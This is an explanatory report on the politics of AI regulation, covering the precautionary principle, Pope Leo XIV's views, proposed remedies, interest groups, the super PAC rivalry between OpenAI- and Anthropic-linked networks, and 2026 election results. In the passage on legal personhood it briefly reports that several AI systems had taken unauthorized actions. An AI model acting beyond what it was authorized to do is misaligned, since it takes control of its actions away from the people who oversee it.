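Collingridge's dilemma applies to rules as well as technologies. Barnett's cap on training could entrench a mistake, since it doesn't cover capabilities a model gains from running for longer. He recognizes this and suggests that governments might also have to monitor how people run models. An opponent could fairly answer that this would turn a modest rule into a much broader one.

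A legislature can reduce the risk by giving a rule an expiry date. Supporters then have to win a second vote to keep it, whereas opponents of a permanent law have to win a vote to repeal it. But an industry can block the renewal, perhaps when the danger is greatest.

Another method is to write a rule now that takes effect only if certain evidence appears. A law might require a developer to stop training if its model could carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. This would avoid restricting a technology that turned out to be harmless. But it depends on someone recognizing the evidence in time, and Barnett doubts that anyone can. He notes that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that officials cannot yet translate test results into a level of risk. If he is right, such a rule is least reliable for the dangers that worry him most, and a rule with an expiry date is the better safeguard.

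Mistakes also differ in how hard they are to correct. A government can repeal a duty to report accidents, though doing so may be politically difficult, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This argument for control is weaker for a long ban on useful research, because repealing the ban would not bring back patients who died without the treatments it delayed.

### The precautionary principle

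People who want to act before the evidence is complete often appeal to the precautionary principle. *The Precautionary Principle* (2006), a post on a trade-law blog, gives the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's definitions of a weak and a strong version. Under the weak version, governments may regulate without decisive evidence of harm. Under the strong version, when an activity carries a significant but uncertain risk of serious damage, governments should stop it until science shows that the damage will not occur. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* describes a broader strong version, which isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage and reverses the burden of proof.

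In 1974, the weak version of the precautionary principle would have allowed a government to restrict CFCs based on a calculation, while the strong version would have required it to.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulating and doing nothing both carry risks, so a principle that forbids every unproven risk forbids every choice. A government that rejects a nuclear plant because of a possible accident may burn more coal, and coal smoke also kills people. Similarly, keeping an AI system out of hospitals may prevent some wrong diagnoses and cause others.

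In *Rescuing the SPP*, Sachs (2011) defends the strong precautionary principle with the example of American chemical regulation, which he considers too weak. He argues that the principle can give practical guidance there. Under a rule that a manufacturer must prove a new chemical safe before selling it, everyone knows what to do.

But such a rule is clear only because it ignores the risks of going without the chemical. Ignoring them may be reasonable when the manufacturer knows more than anyone else about the product and buyers have a good substitute, but it is much harder to defend for the only treatment for a fatal disease. Sunstein's objection defeats the strong version as a general principle, though a legislature can still place the burden of proof on producers in a particular field if it has compared the risks on both sides.

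The weak version withstands his objection, but it only counters the demand for proof of harm before any rule. It does not establish how much evidence is enough or how strict the rule should be.

### Costs to people who never agreed

The argument from consent is that people who profit from a technology should not impose its harms on others unless those people agree or are paid. For example, nobody asked the residents of Oklahoma City whether they wanted eight sonic booms a day. The argument applies even when the harm is not catastrophic, and for noise and pollution the evidence is often good because the damage can be measured and traced to its source.

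Almost every activity puts strangers at some risk, so if each of them had a veto, nobody could drive a car. When regulators delay a drug, the patients who go without it haven't consented either. A society has to let some institution accept risks on its members' behalf, and the argument is strongest as a case for making that institution accountable to the people at risk. An accountable institution could still approve the booms. When a danger crosses borders, even a fair vote in one country leaves out most of the people affected.

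Making companies pay for the harm they cause is often better than banning what they do. An airline could compensate people whose windows its planes break, and a charge on pollution would let polluters decide how best to clean up. Neither works if the harm kills people or costs more than the company can pay.

### Change that is too fast to absorb

Toffler's own argument was about speed, and arithmetic supports part of it. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, of whom 4,000 retire or leave each year. If a machine replaces 4,000 jobs a year, employers can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. If it replaces 20,000 in a year, 16,000 people need new work at once, even though the total number of jobs replaced may eventually be the same.

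Rapid technological change can also weaken cooperation, because people keep agreements partly to protect future dealings. Suppose two firms each earn 3 a year while both keep an agreement. A firm that cheats earns 5 that year, and afterwards each earns 1 a year. If s is the chance that their market lasts another year in its present form, keeping the agreement is worth 3 ÷ (1 − s) and cheating is worth 5 + s ÷ (1 − s). Technological change that keeps remaking the market lowers s. When s is 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14, so the firms cooperate. When s falls to 0.4, keeping the agreement is worth 5 and cheating is worth about 5.7, so the firms do better by cheating.

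Slowing a technology to protect some people makes everyone wait, and in principle it would be better for the government to help those people directly. But Mokyr found that winners rarely compensate losers directly, so workers have good reason to distrust a promise of help. It is also hard to say how fast is too fast. Societies have absorbed computers and the internet since 1970, though not painlessly, and nobody has measured the limit that Toffler feared they would exceed.

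Some people who want AI to slow down also want homes, railways and power lines built faster. They see no contradiction, because they distinguish material progress from technological acceleration. More housing has fairly predictable effects that existing institutions can usually cope with, they argue, whereas a technology that changes how people work, fight and persuade one another may upset the institutions themselves.

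The distinction answers the charge that every critic of AI is an enemy of progress well, but it would make a poor legal test because the two goods overlap. Cars improved transport, but they also changed courtship by taking young couples out of their neighbours' sight. A data center is an ordinary construction project, but it may be used to train an extraordinary model. Much material progress began with inventions whose effects nobody could predict.

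### Private power over public choices

A few companies decide which AI systems to build and when to release them. People who live with the results can't vote the managers out, and those who never bought the product can't switch to a competitor. Supporters of control conclude that institutions that answer to the public should make these decisions.

Barnett also argues that the judgment of people who lead AI companies is suspect. They tend to believe in the technology's benefits and expect enormous personal rewards from it, so they may continue developing it even when the risk to everyone else is too high. This is plausible, but self-interest alone doesn't show that their judgment is wrong, and the same caution applies to an institute that campaigns for a halt.

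The best objection is that control moves power to officials, who have ambitions of their own and can use force. Elections and courts limit them, at least in democracies, but a badly designed rule can strengthen both officials and large companies. Barnett's proposal to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, and encourage them to rent computing from large data centers, might do this. It would make chips easier to track, but it would also make small firms and universities more dependent on a few cloud companies. People who worry mainly about corporate power have reason to oppose it, even if they share his fear of catastrophe.

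### Human responsibility for life and force

Pope Leo XIV has made the best-known religious case for leaving certain decisions to humans. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of Catholic teaching published in May 2026, he called for strong regulation and asked developers to put the common good before profit, according to the Associated Press report *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework*. He returned to these themes in an October 30 address to AI experts at the Vatican.

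In his address *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) said that the future of AI depends on human choices, and that people have a responsibility to guide its uses, change them and sometimes refuse them. He valued a reliable system that serves people above an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control. But he also treated access to the benefits of innovation, including medical care and knowledge, as a matter of justice, quoting the encyclical.

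Leo is firmest about decisions on human life, freedom and the use of force, which he said must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control. He warned that a person on a list of suspects or in a border database can become a mere piece of data. The encyclical calls for AI to be "disarmed", and Leo urged the states due to meet in Geneva that November to move toward a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

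The strongest reply is that a machine might make fewer fatal mistakes than a frightened soldier. If so, insisting on a human decision would lead to more deaths. Leo's argument is about who is responsible for the decision, which greater accuracy doesn't settle. But a state could let a machine choose and still hold its commander responsible, so accountability alone may not justify a complete ban.

Human control can also be nominal. An official who has to review 1,000 names in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. Leo's demand that control be informed and effective would rule this out, but meeting it would remove much of the speed that made the system attractive.

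He also opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, because people harmed by them might then confront a faceless entity while the humans responsible were hidden. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'* noted that several AI systems had recently taken unauthorized actions, which gave the question practical importance. Leo added that machines have no body and feel no joy or pain. That claim is contested, but his legal conclusion doesn't depend on it. The law already treats companies as persons although nobody thinks a company feels pain, and companies sometimes shield the people behind them.

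Leo thought the ethical principles were largely known and that institutions, especially international ones, were most urgently needed to apply them. He asked for common standards, independent supervision and clear ways to hold people responsible. These proposals resemble Toffler's ombudsman and appraisal agency on a larger scale, and they leave the same hard question of how much power to give such institutions.

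### From disclosure to a ban

Supporters of control disagree most about remedies. Disclosure is the mildest remedy. Barnett wants developers to report what their models can do, any serious incidents and how many chips they hold, and wants the law to protect employees who reveal dangers. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose licensing, accept much of this. Disclosure gives officials information they lack, but it doesn't stop a company from reporting a danger and carrying on.

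Testing goes further, especially if outsiders do it. Barnett suggests independent audits, staff interviews, and government inspectors stationed permanently at AI companies, as they are at American nuclear plants. A test helps only if it covers the right danger and someone has the authority to act on a bad result.

Liability leaves the decision to the company but makes it pay for the harm it causes. It suits people who object mainly to uncompensated harm, and officials don't have to predict what will go wrong. It works badly for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, up to the amount insurers could pay.

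Licensing makes developers get permission first, which puts the burden of proof on them, as the strong precautionary principle would. It appeals to people who think courts would act too late. Other supporters of control fear that a licensing office would favor the largest companies.

A pause stops some activity for a limited time and is most useful if researchers or governments use that time well. A ban is meant to last, but it can be narrow. Leo, for example, wants to ban lethal autonomous weapons but also wants the benefits of AI to reach more people. Barnett's cap would forbid the largest training runs but leave existing models in use.

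These differences stem from a disagreement about how much certainty a government needs. Barnett accepts that close monitoring of training is less useful to governments that will settle for a lower level of safety and rely on liability or company reports. That level is enough for people who expect AI to cause ordinary accidents, but not for those who expect a single irreversible one. Both groups can support a disclosure law, though the first may want nothing more and the second may see it as preparation for a halt.

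## Which groups and parties want AI controlled, and which do not?

Few of the groups fighting over AI want to control all of it or none of it. A chip maker may oppose export controls but have no opinion on chatbots for children, while a parents' group may care only about the chatbots. The table lists what each main group could gain or lose.

| Group | Reasons to want control | Reasons to resist it |
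|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developers** (companies that train the most capable models) | Public trust, and limits on careless rivals | Delays, audits and liability |
| **Venture investors** | One national rule is simpler for start-ups than fifty state rules | Compliance costs and slower growth |
| **Chip and data center firms** | Predictable rules | Export controls cut sales, and local bans stop building |
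| **Construction workers and their unions** | Better pay and training as conditions of a permit | A ban on data centers would cost jobs |
| **Creative workers** | Payment for work that developers use in training | Some use the tools themselves |
| **Parents' groups** | Age checks and parental controls | Less privacy, and less access to useful tools |
| **Churches** | Human responsibility for grave decisions | Slower access to medicine and knowledge |
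| **AI safety groups** | A lower risk of catastrophe | A weak law may displace stricter ones |
| **Security officials** | Early warning of dangerous models | Limits on their own use of AI |
| **State legislators** | Credit with voters, and power over a major industry | Lost investment, and well-funded opponents |

Most groups have reasons both to support and to oppose controls on AI, so their position often depends on the details of a rule. OpenAI (2026) favors incentives for project labor agreements, which set pay and conditions before building starts. Such agreements give construction unions, but not unions of writers or office workers, a reason to side with AI companies against a ban on data centers. OpenAI also supports a coalition of parents' groups that wants safeguards for teenagers. In Yandle's terms the parents are the "Baptists", and a company that joins them gains a say in the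 details of the rules.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds schools, health care, financial services, lawyers and media companies to the list. AI threatens their income, and each could press a central regulator for protection. For example, a ban on legal advice from chatbots would protect lawyers from competition as well as clients from bad advice.

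Security officials have acted both for and against limits on AI. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the administration considered having the government review powerful models before release, an idea its officials had once mocked. Yet the Defense Department named Anthropic, a frontier developer, a supply chain risk during a dispute over military uses of AI. Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* lists lethal autonomous weapons among the issues in the dispute, and reports that a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March 2026. If the department was retaliating against the company for its terms, the case fits the theory that people in power resist limits on a technology that strengthens them.

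State legislators come closest to Wilson's policy entrepreneurs. Alex Bores of New York, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado each led the effort to pass an AI law in their state and then ran for Congress. Federal preemption would threaten the laws that made them well known.

### The split among AI companies

In August 2025 a group of technology executives and investors launched Leading the Future, a network built around a super PAC, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not donate to candidates. Fortune (2025) named Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz as its main backers. The network supports candidates of both parties who prefer light national rules over separate state rules.

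Anthropic has given $40 million to a rival group, Public First Action. The group's priorities include more openness from AI companies, export controls on chips, and no preemption of state laws without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thinks Leading the Future might never have existed if Anthropic had not promoted state laws.

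The two sides' demands are closer than their rivalry suggests. In its agenda, OpenAI endorses frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and asks Congress to require federal evaluations of the most capable models. It would let federal law override state laws on the same risks only once a comprehensive framework is in place. Even Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, backed an Illinois AI bill. Gizmodo reported that the group objected to one provision, a requirement for outside audits, because it feared that auditors might be political or lack expertise.

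Anthropic (2026) calls for independent evaluations, civil penalties and, ultimately, a way for governments to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agenda does not include a power to block releases. Both companies can accept a federal law that displaces state ones, so they disagree mainly about how strict that law should be.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, writes that a slow Congress favors Leading the Future and a patchwork of state rules favors Anthropic's side. The first claim is doubtful, because while Congress does nothing, states can keep passing the laws that Leading the Future wants to stop.

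It is also hard to say how far each company is responsible for the money. OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that Brockman had donated in a personal capacity, and that it did not direct Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* objects that this leaves out the role of OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, in setting up the network. OpenAI's statement may be literally true and still make the company seem more distant from the network than it is.

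Anthropic's account of its gifts also needs scrutiny. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the first gift as money to back candidates. Anthropic later said that neither gift could be used to influence an election. But Public First Action is tied to two super PACs, and a large gift for education can free other money for campaigns. Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favors AI safeguards.

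Some of OpenAI's staff disagree with its president, Greg Brockman. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that the company's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, although Brockman's side was trying to defeat him. According to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, Brockman told staff in June that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million and felt terrible about the distraction it had caused.

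Some outsiders regard the two camps as a single interest. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) combines their donations, which total more than $180 million, and treats both camps' spending as an attempt by a tiny group of companies and investors to choose their own regulators. This is a fair complaint about the process, but it hides a policy difference, because one camp is paying for stricter rules than the other wants.

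### Conviction or competitive advantage?

A company that asks for regulation may believe that its technology is dangerous, expect the rules to hurt its rivals more than itself, or both. Observers cannot tell which from the company's own statements.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews, held early in 2024, with AI policy experts who did not work for companies that develop general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those experts doubted that this was happening. One said that developers had not yet turned their models into a successful business, which is no longer true. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, since that already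 keeps small firms out.

The experts gave several explanations for why some companies do ask for rules. Some may sincerely put public safety first. Others may want political credit while a competitor is behaving unpopularly. A large company may also want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to catch up. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

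*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how safety work can hold off binding rules. Companies test their models and promise to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. They present the tests as rigorous enough to support these voluntary promises, but call the science of testing too young to support a law. OpenAI called such evaluations "nascent" in 2023. In 2024 Anthropic said the same about the science, and called it "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

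Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere. An engineer could honestly believe that a test is the best available but too crude to write into law. But immature science is a poor excuse for opposing every rule, since a duty to report accidents doesn't depend on how good the tests are.

Comparing what a company would lose and gain from a rule can help show why it supports the rule. Suppose a rule would cost a company $50 million a year. If the rule also moved $200 million of profit from rivals to the company, self-interest would be enough to explain its support. If it moved only $10 million, the company would be $40 million worse off, and its support would need another explanation, such as conviction, concern for reputation or fear of a harsher law. Outsiders rarely know these figures, so they must rely on rougher evidence.

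A company's support for a rule is better evidence of conviction when the rule demands more than the company already does. A developer that already publishes its safety plans proves little by backing a law that requires publication. Anthropic's request for a power to block releases is stronger evidence, because such a power would probably affect the companies with the most capable models first. According to Baeza Garcia, the government had recently imposed export controls on Anthropic's best models and lifted them after the company added safeguards. Anthropic still asked for the power in July. It may, however, prefer a predictable legal process to sudden orders, and asking for a law that may never pass carries little risk. Its support would be stronger evidence if a bill containing the power were close to passing.

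Anthropic's support for tighter export controls on chips is weak evidence of whether security or commercial interest motivates it, because the controls would both serve the security aims it describes and slow its Chinese competitors. Its change of position since 2024 is also ambiguous, because models have become more dangerous, as the company says, but it has also become better able to afford compliance.

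The same test applies to the other side's statements. OpenAI says it supports preemption only with a comprehensive federal framework, so it should oppose a bill that preempts state laws without one. If Build American AI objects only to unqualified auditors, it should accept a version of the Illinois rule that requires qualified ones. Andreessen Horowitz's claim that it is defending start-ups would be more convincing if the firm also opposed rules that favored the companies it has invested in over other start-ups.

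Employees' donations are useful evidence of their convictions when they go against the donors' financial interests. OpenAI employees who own company shares and donate in support of stricter rules may be lowering the value of those shares. Anthropic employees' donations match their executives' politics and fit both conviction and self-interest, so they are weaker evidence. At both companies, the employees who donate may not be typical of the staff.

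Public records show only some of the influence on AI regulation. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to American agencies about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups did, and the study found little sign that companies were using comments alone to control what regulators know. But the experts in the 2024 interviews described influence through dinners, private meetings and former government staff, which public comments would not show.

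On the whole, this evidence supports the fear that rules will be too weak better than the theory that AI companies want strict rules to crush small competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such rules in recent decades. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) still sees a danger of capture, which can happen even if every company is sincere, because legislators who don't understand AI ask the dominant companies for advice, and those companies have a stake in the answer.

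### What parties say in 33 parliaments

The widest evidence on political parties' positions comes from speeches. In *Meeting the Coming Wave* (September 2026), the political scientists Juliana Chueri and Petter Törnberg examined 1,514,950 speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 to find out what parties say about AI and work.

The researchers searched for words related to AI and automation in many languages, which produced 19,411 speeches. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read these and found 5,317 that connected AI to work. It labelled each one by whether the speaker saw a threat, an opportunity or both, and by which responses the speaker proposed. The model was not given the speaker's party. It agreed with a human coder on whether a speech concerned AI and work in 97.8 percent of the 538 speeches that both had coded. Agreement fell to 85.8 percent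 on 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty.

Chueri and Törnberg sorted the proposals into four kinds. Enablement and investment, such as help for firms that adopt AI, made up 55.2 percent. Regulation and restriction accounted for 21.8 percent, and training for 20.6 percent. Compensation, including unemployment benefits and shorter working hours, made up only 2.3 percent. Much of the earlier research assumed that automation would lead to demands for compensation, but Chueri and Törnberg had expected regulation and enablement to be more prominent because AI's effects on work are still unsettled.

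To compare parties, they estimated the probability p that a speech contains a given label:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = baseline + year + party family + country + individual party

The last two terms keep one unusual country, or one party that speaks often, from distorting the result for a whole party family. Party families discussed AI and work about equally often, but what they said differed greatly. The shares below can add up to more than 100 percent because a speech may mention both a threat and an opportunity.

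| Party family | Threat or opportunity? | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| **Radical left** | Threat in about 90 percent of speeches with a clear view, opportunity in fewer than a third | Regulation and restriction |
| **Greens** | More often a threat | Evenly split between regulation and enablement |
| **Social democrats** | Both about equally | Enablement, with a substantial minority for regulation |
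| **Liberals, conservatives and Christian democrats** | Opportunity in roughly 80 to 86 percent, threat in about a third | Enablement |
| **Radical right** | Almost the same as the mainstream right, with slightly more mention of threats | Enablement |

Parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to favor enabling it, even after the researchers accounted for party family, country and year. Opposition parties talked more about threats and regulation. The gap may exist because governments are held responsible for economic growth and buy technology themselves, but the study does not show that winning office changes a party's position.

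The radical right's position is surprising because several earlier studies found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support radical-right parties, which would seem to give those parties a good reason to attack AI. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that parties fit a new issue into their usual themes. National strength and the fear of falling behind suit the radical right, while workplace regulation and union rights do not. The radical right can also blame workers' insecurity on immigration or elites.

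Another possible explanation is that AI threatens different workers. Some of the earlier research concerned industrial robots, which replace factory workers, whereas language models threaten many office jobs. A radical-right party could therefore welcome AI without offending the factory workers it has won over. These parties might stop welcoming AI if it visibly put their own supporters out of work.

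Speakers who wanted regulation also wanted different things from it. In a rougher analysis of topics, 36.1 percent of the regulation category concerned copyright and the protection of creative work and the media, and 27.2 percent concerned safeguards against job losses. Another 23.7 percent concerned rules meant to be compatible with innovation, and only 13 percent concerned matters such as surveillance and management by algorithm. Creative workers thus seem to have been unusually good at getting legislators to take up their cause.

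Speeches about work leave out much of the conflict over AI. A speech in favor of banning autonomous weapons or protecting children from chatbots would not count unless it also mentioned jobs. A party may also praise investment in its speeches while voting for safeguards. The study covers only countries with suitable records, and a period before AI's effects on employment had become clear. Even in 2026, speeches on AI and work made up well under 1 percent of the total, so the parties' positions may not be firm.

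### Divided parties in the United States

American legislators, like those in Canada, Taiwan and Germany, mostly described AI as an opportunity for work. But a study of speeches about work would largely miss the sharpest disagreements among Republicans, which have been about children and the powers of the states.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025) recounts that the proposal failed after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support. She wanted Congress to pass national protections for children and for privacy before it stopped states from acting. The White House later asked Congress again to override burdensome state laws. Trump officials also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska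 and Tennessee, who had their own authority to defend as well as opinions about AI, to weaken or drop their AI bills.

The campaign networks do not divide neatly by party either. Leading the Future and Public First Action each have separate affiliates for Democrats and Republicans. In Texas, a group allied with Public First Action supported Alex Mealer, a Republican candidate for Congress. She told The Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules and hoped to help write President Trump's AI framework into law. That framework would override many of the state laws that Public First Action wants to keep.

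On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill in March 2026 to impose a federal moratorium on new AI data centers. Sanders had earlier released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. The radical left in other countries takes a similar position, but many Democrats would rather regulate AI companies than halt construction. Colin Allred, a Democratic candidate in Texas, wanted to embrace the good sides of AI and regulate the rest. Democrats who support a moratorium also risk angering allies in the construction unions, whose members would lose work.

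## What has election money achieved in the fight over AI?

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. The two groups share a strategist, according to Citation Needed, which tracks technology companies' political spending. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the strategy as gathering a very large fund, punishing candidates who favor rules the donors oppose, and giving money to allies and possible allies in both parties.

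Fairshake's best-known target in 2024 was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and a critic of crypto. The group took credit when he lost. White (2026) recalls in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Rewarding candidates cost less than punishing them, because Fairshake gave fairly small sums to many who were going to win anyway. This earned goodwill and produced an impressive win rate.

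The method seemed to work. According to CNA's *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, legislators the crypto industry had helped elect later worked together to pass a law promoting stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar. But the industry had also grown close to President Trump, so its campaign spending doesn't fully explain this success.

### The two networks

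Leading the Future and its rival, Public First, have almost the same structure. Each has super PACs for the two parties and a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Light national rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards, and no override without strong federal rules |
| **Democratic arm** | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
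| **Republican arm** | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| **Nonprofit** | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| **Main donors** | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, its executives and its staff |

Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its main committee's filings show only about $76 million by mid-October. Much of the difference may be in Build American AI, a nonprofit that had about $50 million in August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The nonprofit also launched another super PAC, Building the Future, in August.

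A third group, Guardrails Alliance, started in June with support from technology workers and Democratic organizers. It campaigns for stricter AI rules and workers' rights, and against what it sees as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. At the end of June it had nearly $400,000, while Leading the Future had $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Meta has its own super PACs. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) put Meta's contributions at $110 million, much of it meant for fights over state laws.

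### Advertisements that leave out AI

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's money paid for one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another that promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates likewise praised or criticized Trump depending on which voters they wanted to reach. The advertisements Koltai uses to illustrate this did not mention AI.

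One reason the advertisements left out AI is that it is unpopular, but that can't explain why Public First, whose call for safeguards is popular, left it out too. A better explanation is that the advertisements are aimed at voters, who respond to the subjects they care about most, and in 2026 AI was seldom one of them. Donors can still reach the candidate this way, because the candidate knows who paid for an advertisement whatever it is about.

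Some advertisements did raise AI. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) describes an early one that opposed Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, and warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". But where voters heard nothing about AI, the election result is weak evidence of what they thought of it.

### The 2026 results

Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates (59 percent) won, NDTV Profit reported after the November vote. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. With two of its races still undecided, its final win rate must be between 85 and 90 percent.

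The two spending totals add up to $117 million, but White's tracker counted only $79 million of AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The tracker leaves out state contests, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future's network spent more than $2 million. Public First's own figure may also include issue advertising by its nonprofit.

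Transfers between committees can also inflate spending totals. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026) reports that Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.2 million by October 14, $47 million of it to other committees. If the main committee gives Think Big $20 million and Think Big spends it on advertisements, adding the two payments gives $40 million.

Even the larger totals are small for American elections. Elon Musk alone gave more than $445 million, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reported that the main Republican super PAC for Senate races spent more than $558 million. Total spending on political advertising passed $11 billion. The $79 million that AI groups spent on congressional races equals about 0.7 percent of that, though it was concentrated in a few contests.

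### The attack on Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Its network spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Other totals for the race range from $21 million to $29 million, mainly because some include more groups, such as a super PAC funded by the crypto investor Chris Larsen that spent $3.3 million to support Bores.

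Bores lost on June 23. With 85 percent of the vote counted, he had 35 percent, against 39.1 percent for Micah Lasher, another state legislator, according to HR NEWS (2026). Lasher had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him. He was already the favorite, as Rogelberg notes, so he might well have won without any spending by AI groups. Bores's supporters outspent his attackers, so the result doesn't show whether AI money as a whole helped or hurt him. It may have helped by making him famous as the candidate the industry feared.

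Leading the Future gained little on policy, because Lasher had co-sponsored the same AI law and promised to pursue the same agenda. On election night he told both AI camps that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future did not celebrate. According to a news report reposted by Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy thought it was unlikely to repeat such an attack. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, later said through a spokesperson that he would give no more.

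Still, the race could encourage other legislators to vote for AI rules but leave the leading to someone else. Lasher had supported the law and no AI group attacked him, while Bores had led the effort and faced an $8 million campaign. In Wilson's account of regulation, rules that impose concentrated costs rarely pass unless somebody leads. The Bores race is also the clearest case in the conflict over AI of the first of the five marks of bitterness, money spent to defeat opponents. The regulators' side spent smaller amounts for the same purpose. Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado, and Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against a Republican candidate in North Carolina.

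### The South Carolina Senate race

Senator Lindsey Graham won the Republican nomination for another term in June and died on July 11. His sister Darline, who had worked in state government for 30 years but never sought office, took over his seat and was expected to be a placeholder. Trump encouraged her to run for the full term. She won a ten-way primary in August after a runoff against Representative Ralph Norman, who then refused to campaign with her (Wilson and Adcox 2026, *SC elects first Democrat to US Senate in 28 years*).

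Graham's Democratic opponent was Annie Andrews, a pediatrician who talked mostly about health care and the cost of living. Andrews had more money and spent some of it on advertisements about "Data Center Darline", according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the Final Days of Darline Graham's Reluctant Senate Run*. As the race tightened, American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million to help Graham, according to Stan, though other tallies put the total at about $4.1 million. The main Republican super PAC for Senate races committed another $5 million.

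Andrews won by 51.1 percent to 46.6 percent in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you" (quoted in Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

The evidence for that is thin. On the same day, the Republican candidate for governor won with 51.6 percent and received about 99,000 more votes than Graham, so the national swing against Republicans was not enough to explain her defeat. Something about her or her campaign must also have mattered. It could have been data centers, but she had also said in a debate that "national security is not my thing", and many of Norman's supporters resented her nomination. Some of them wrote in his name, but write-in votes alone did not defeat her, since all votes for anyone other than the two main candidates came to 2.2 percent, about half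 of Andrews's margin. The race does show that nearly $5 million of AI money was not enough to elect a weak candidate in a bad year for her party.

### Why win rates say little

Suppose a super PAC backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and 8 who each have a 25 percent chance. If its money has no effect at all, the expected number of winners is

40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.25 = 41.2.

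That is almost exactly Leading the Future's score. The chances are made up, but the group did put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

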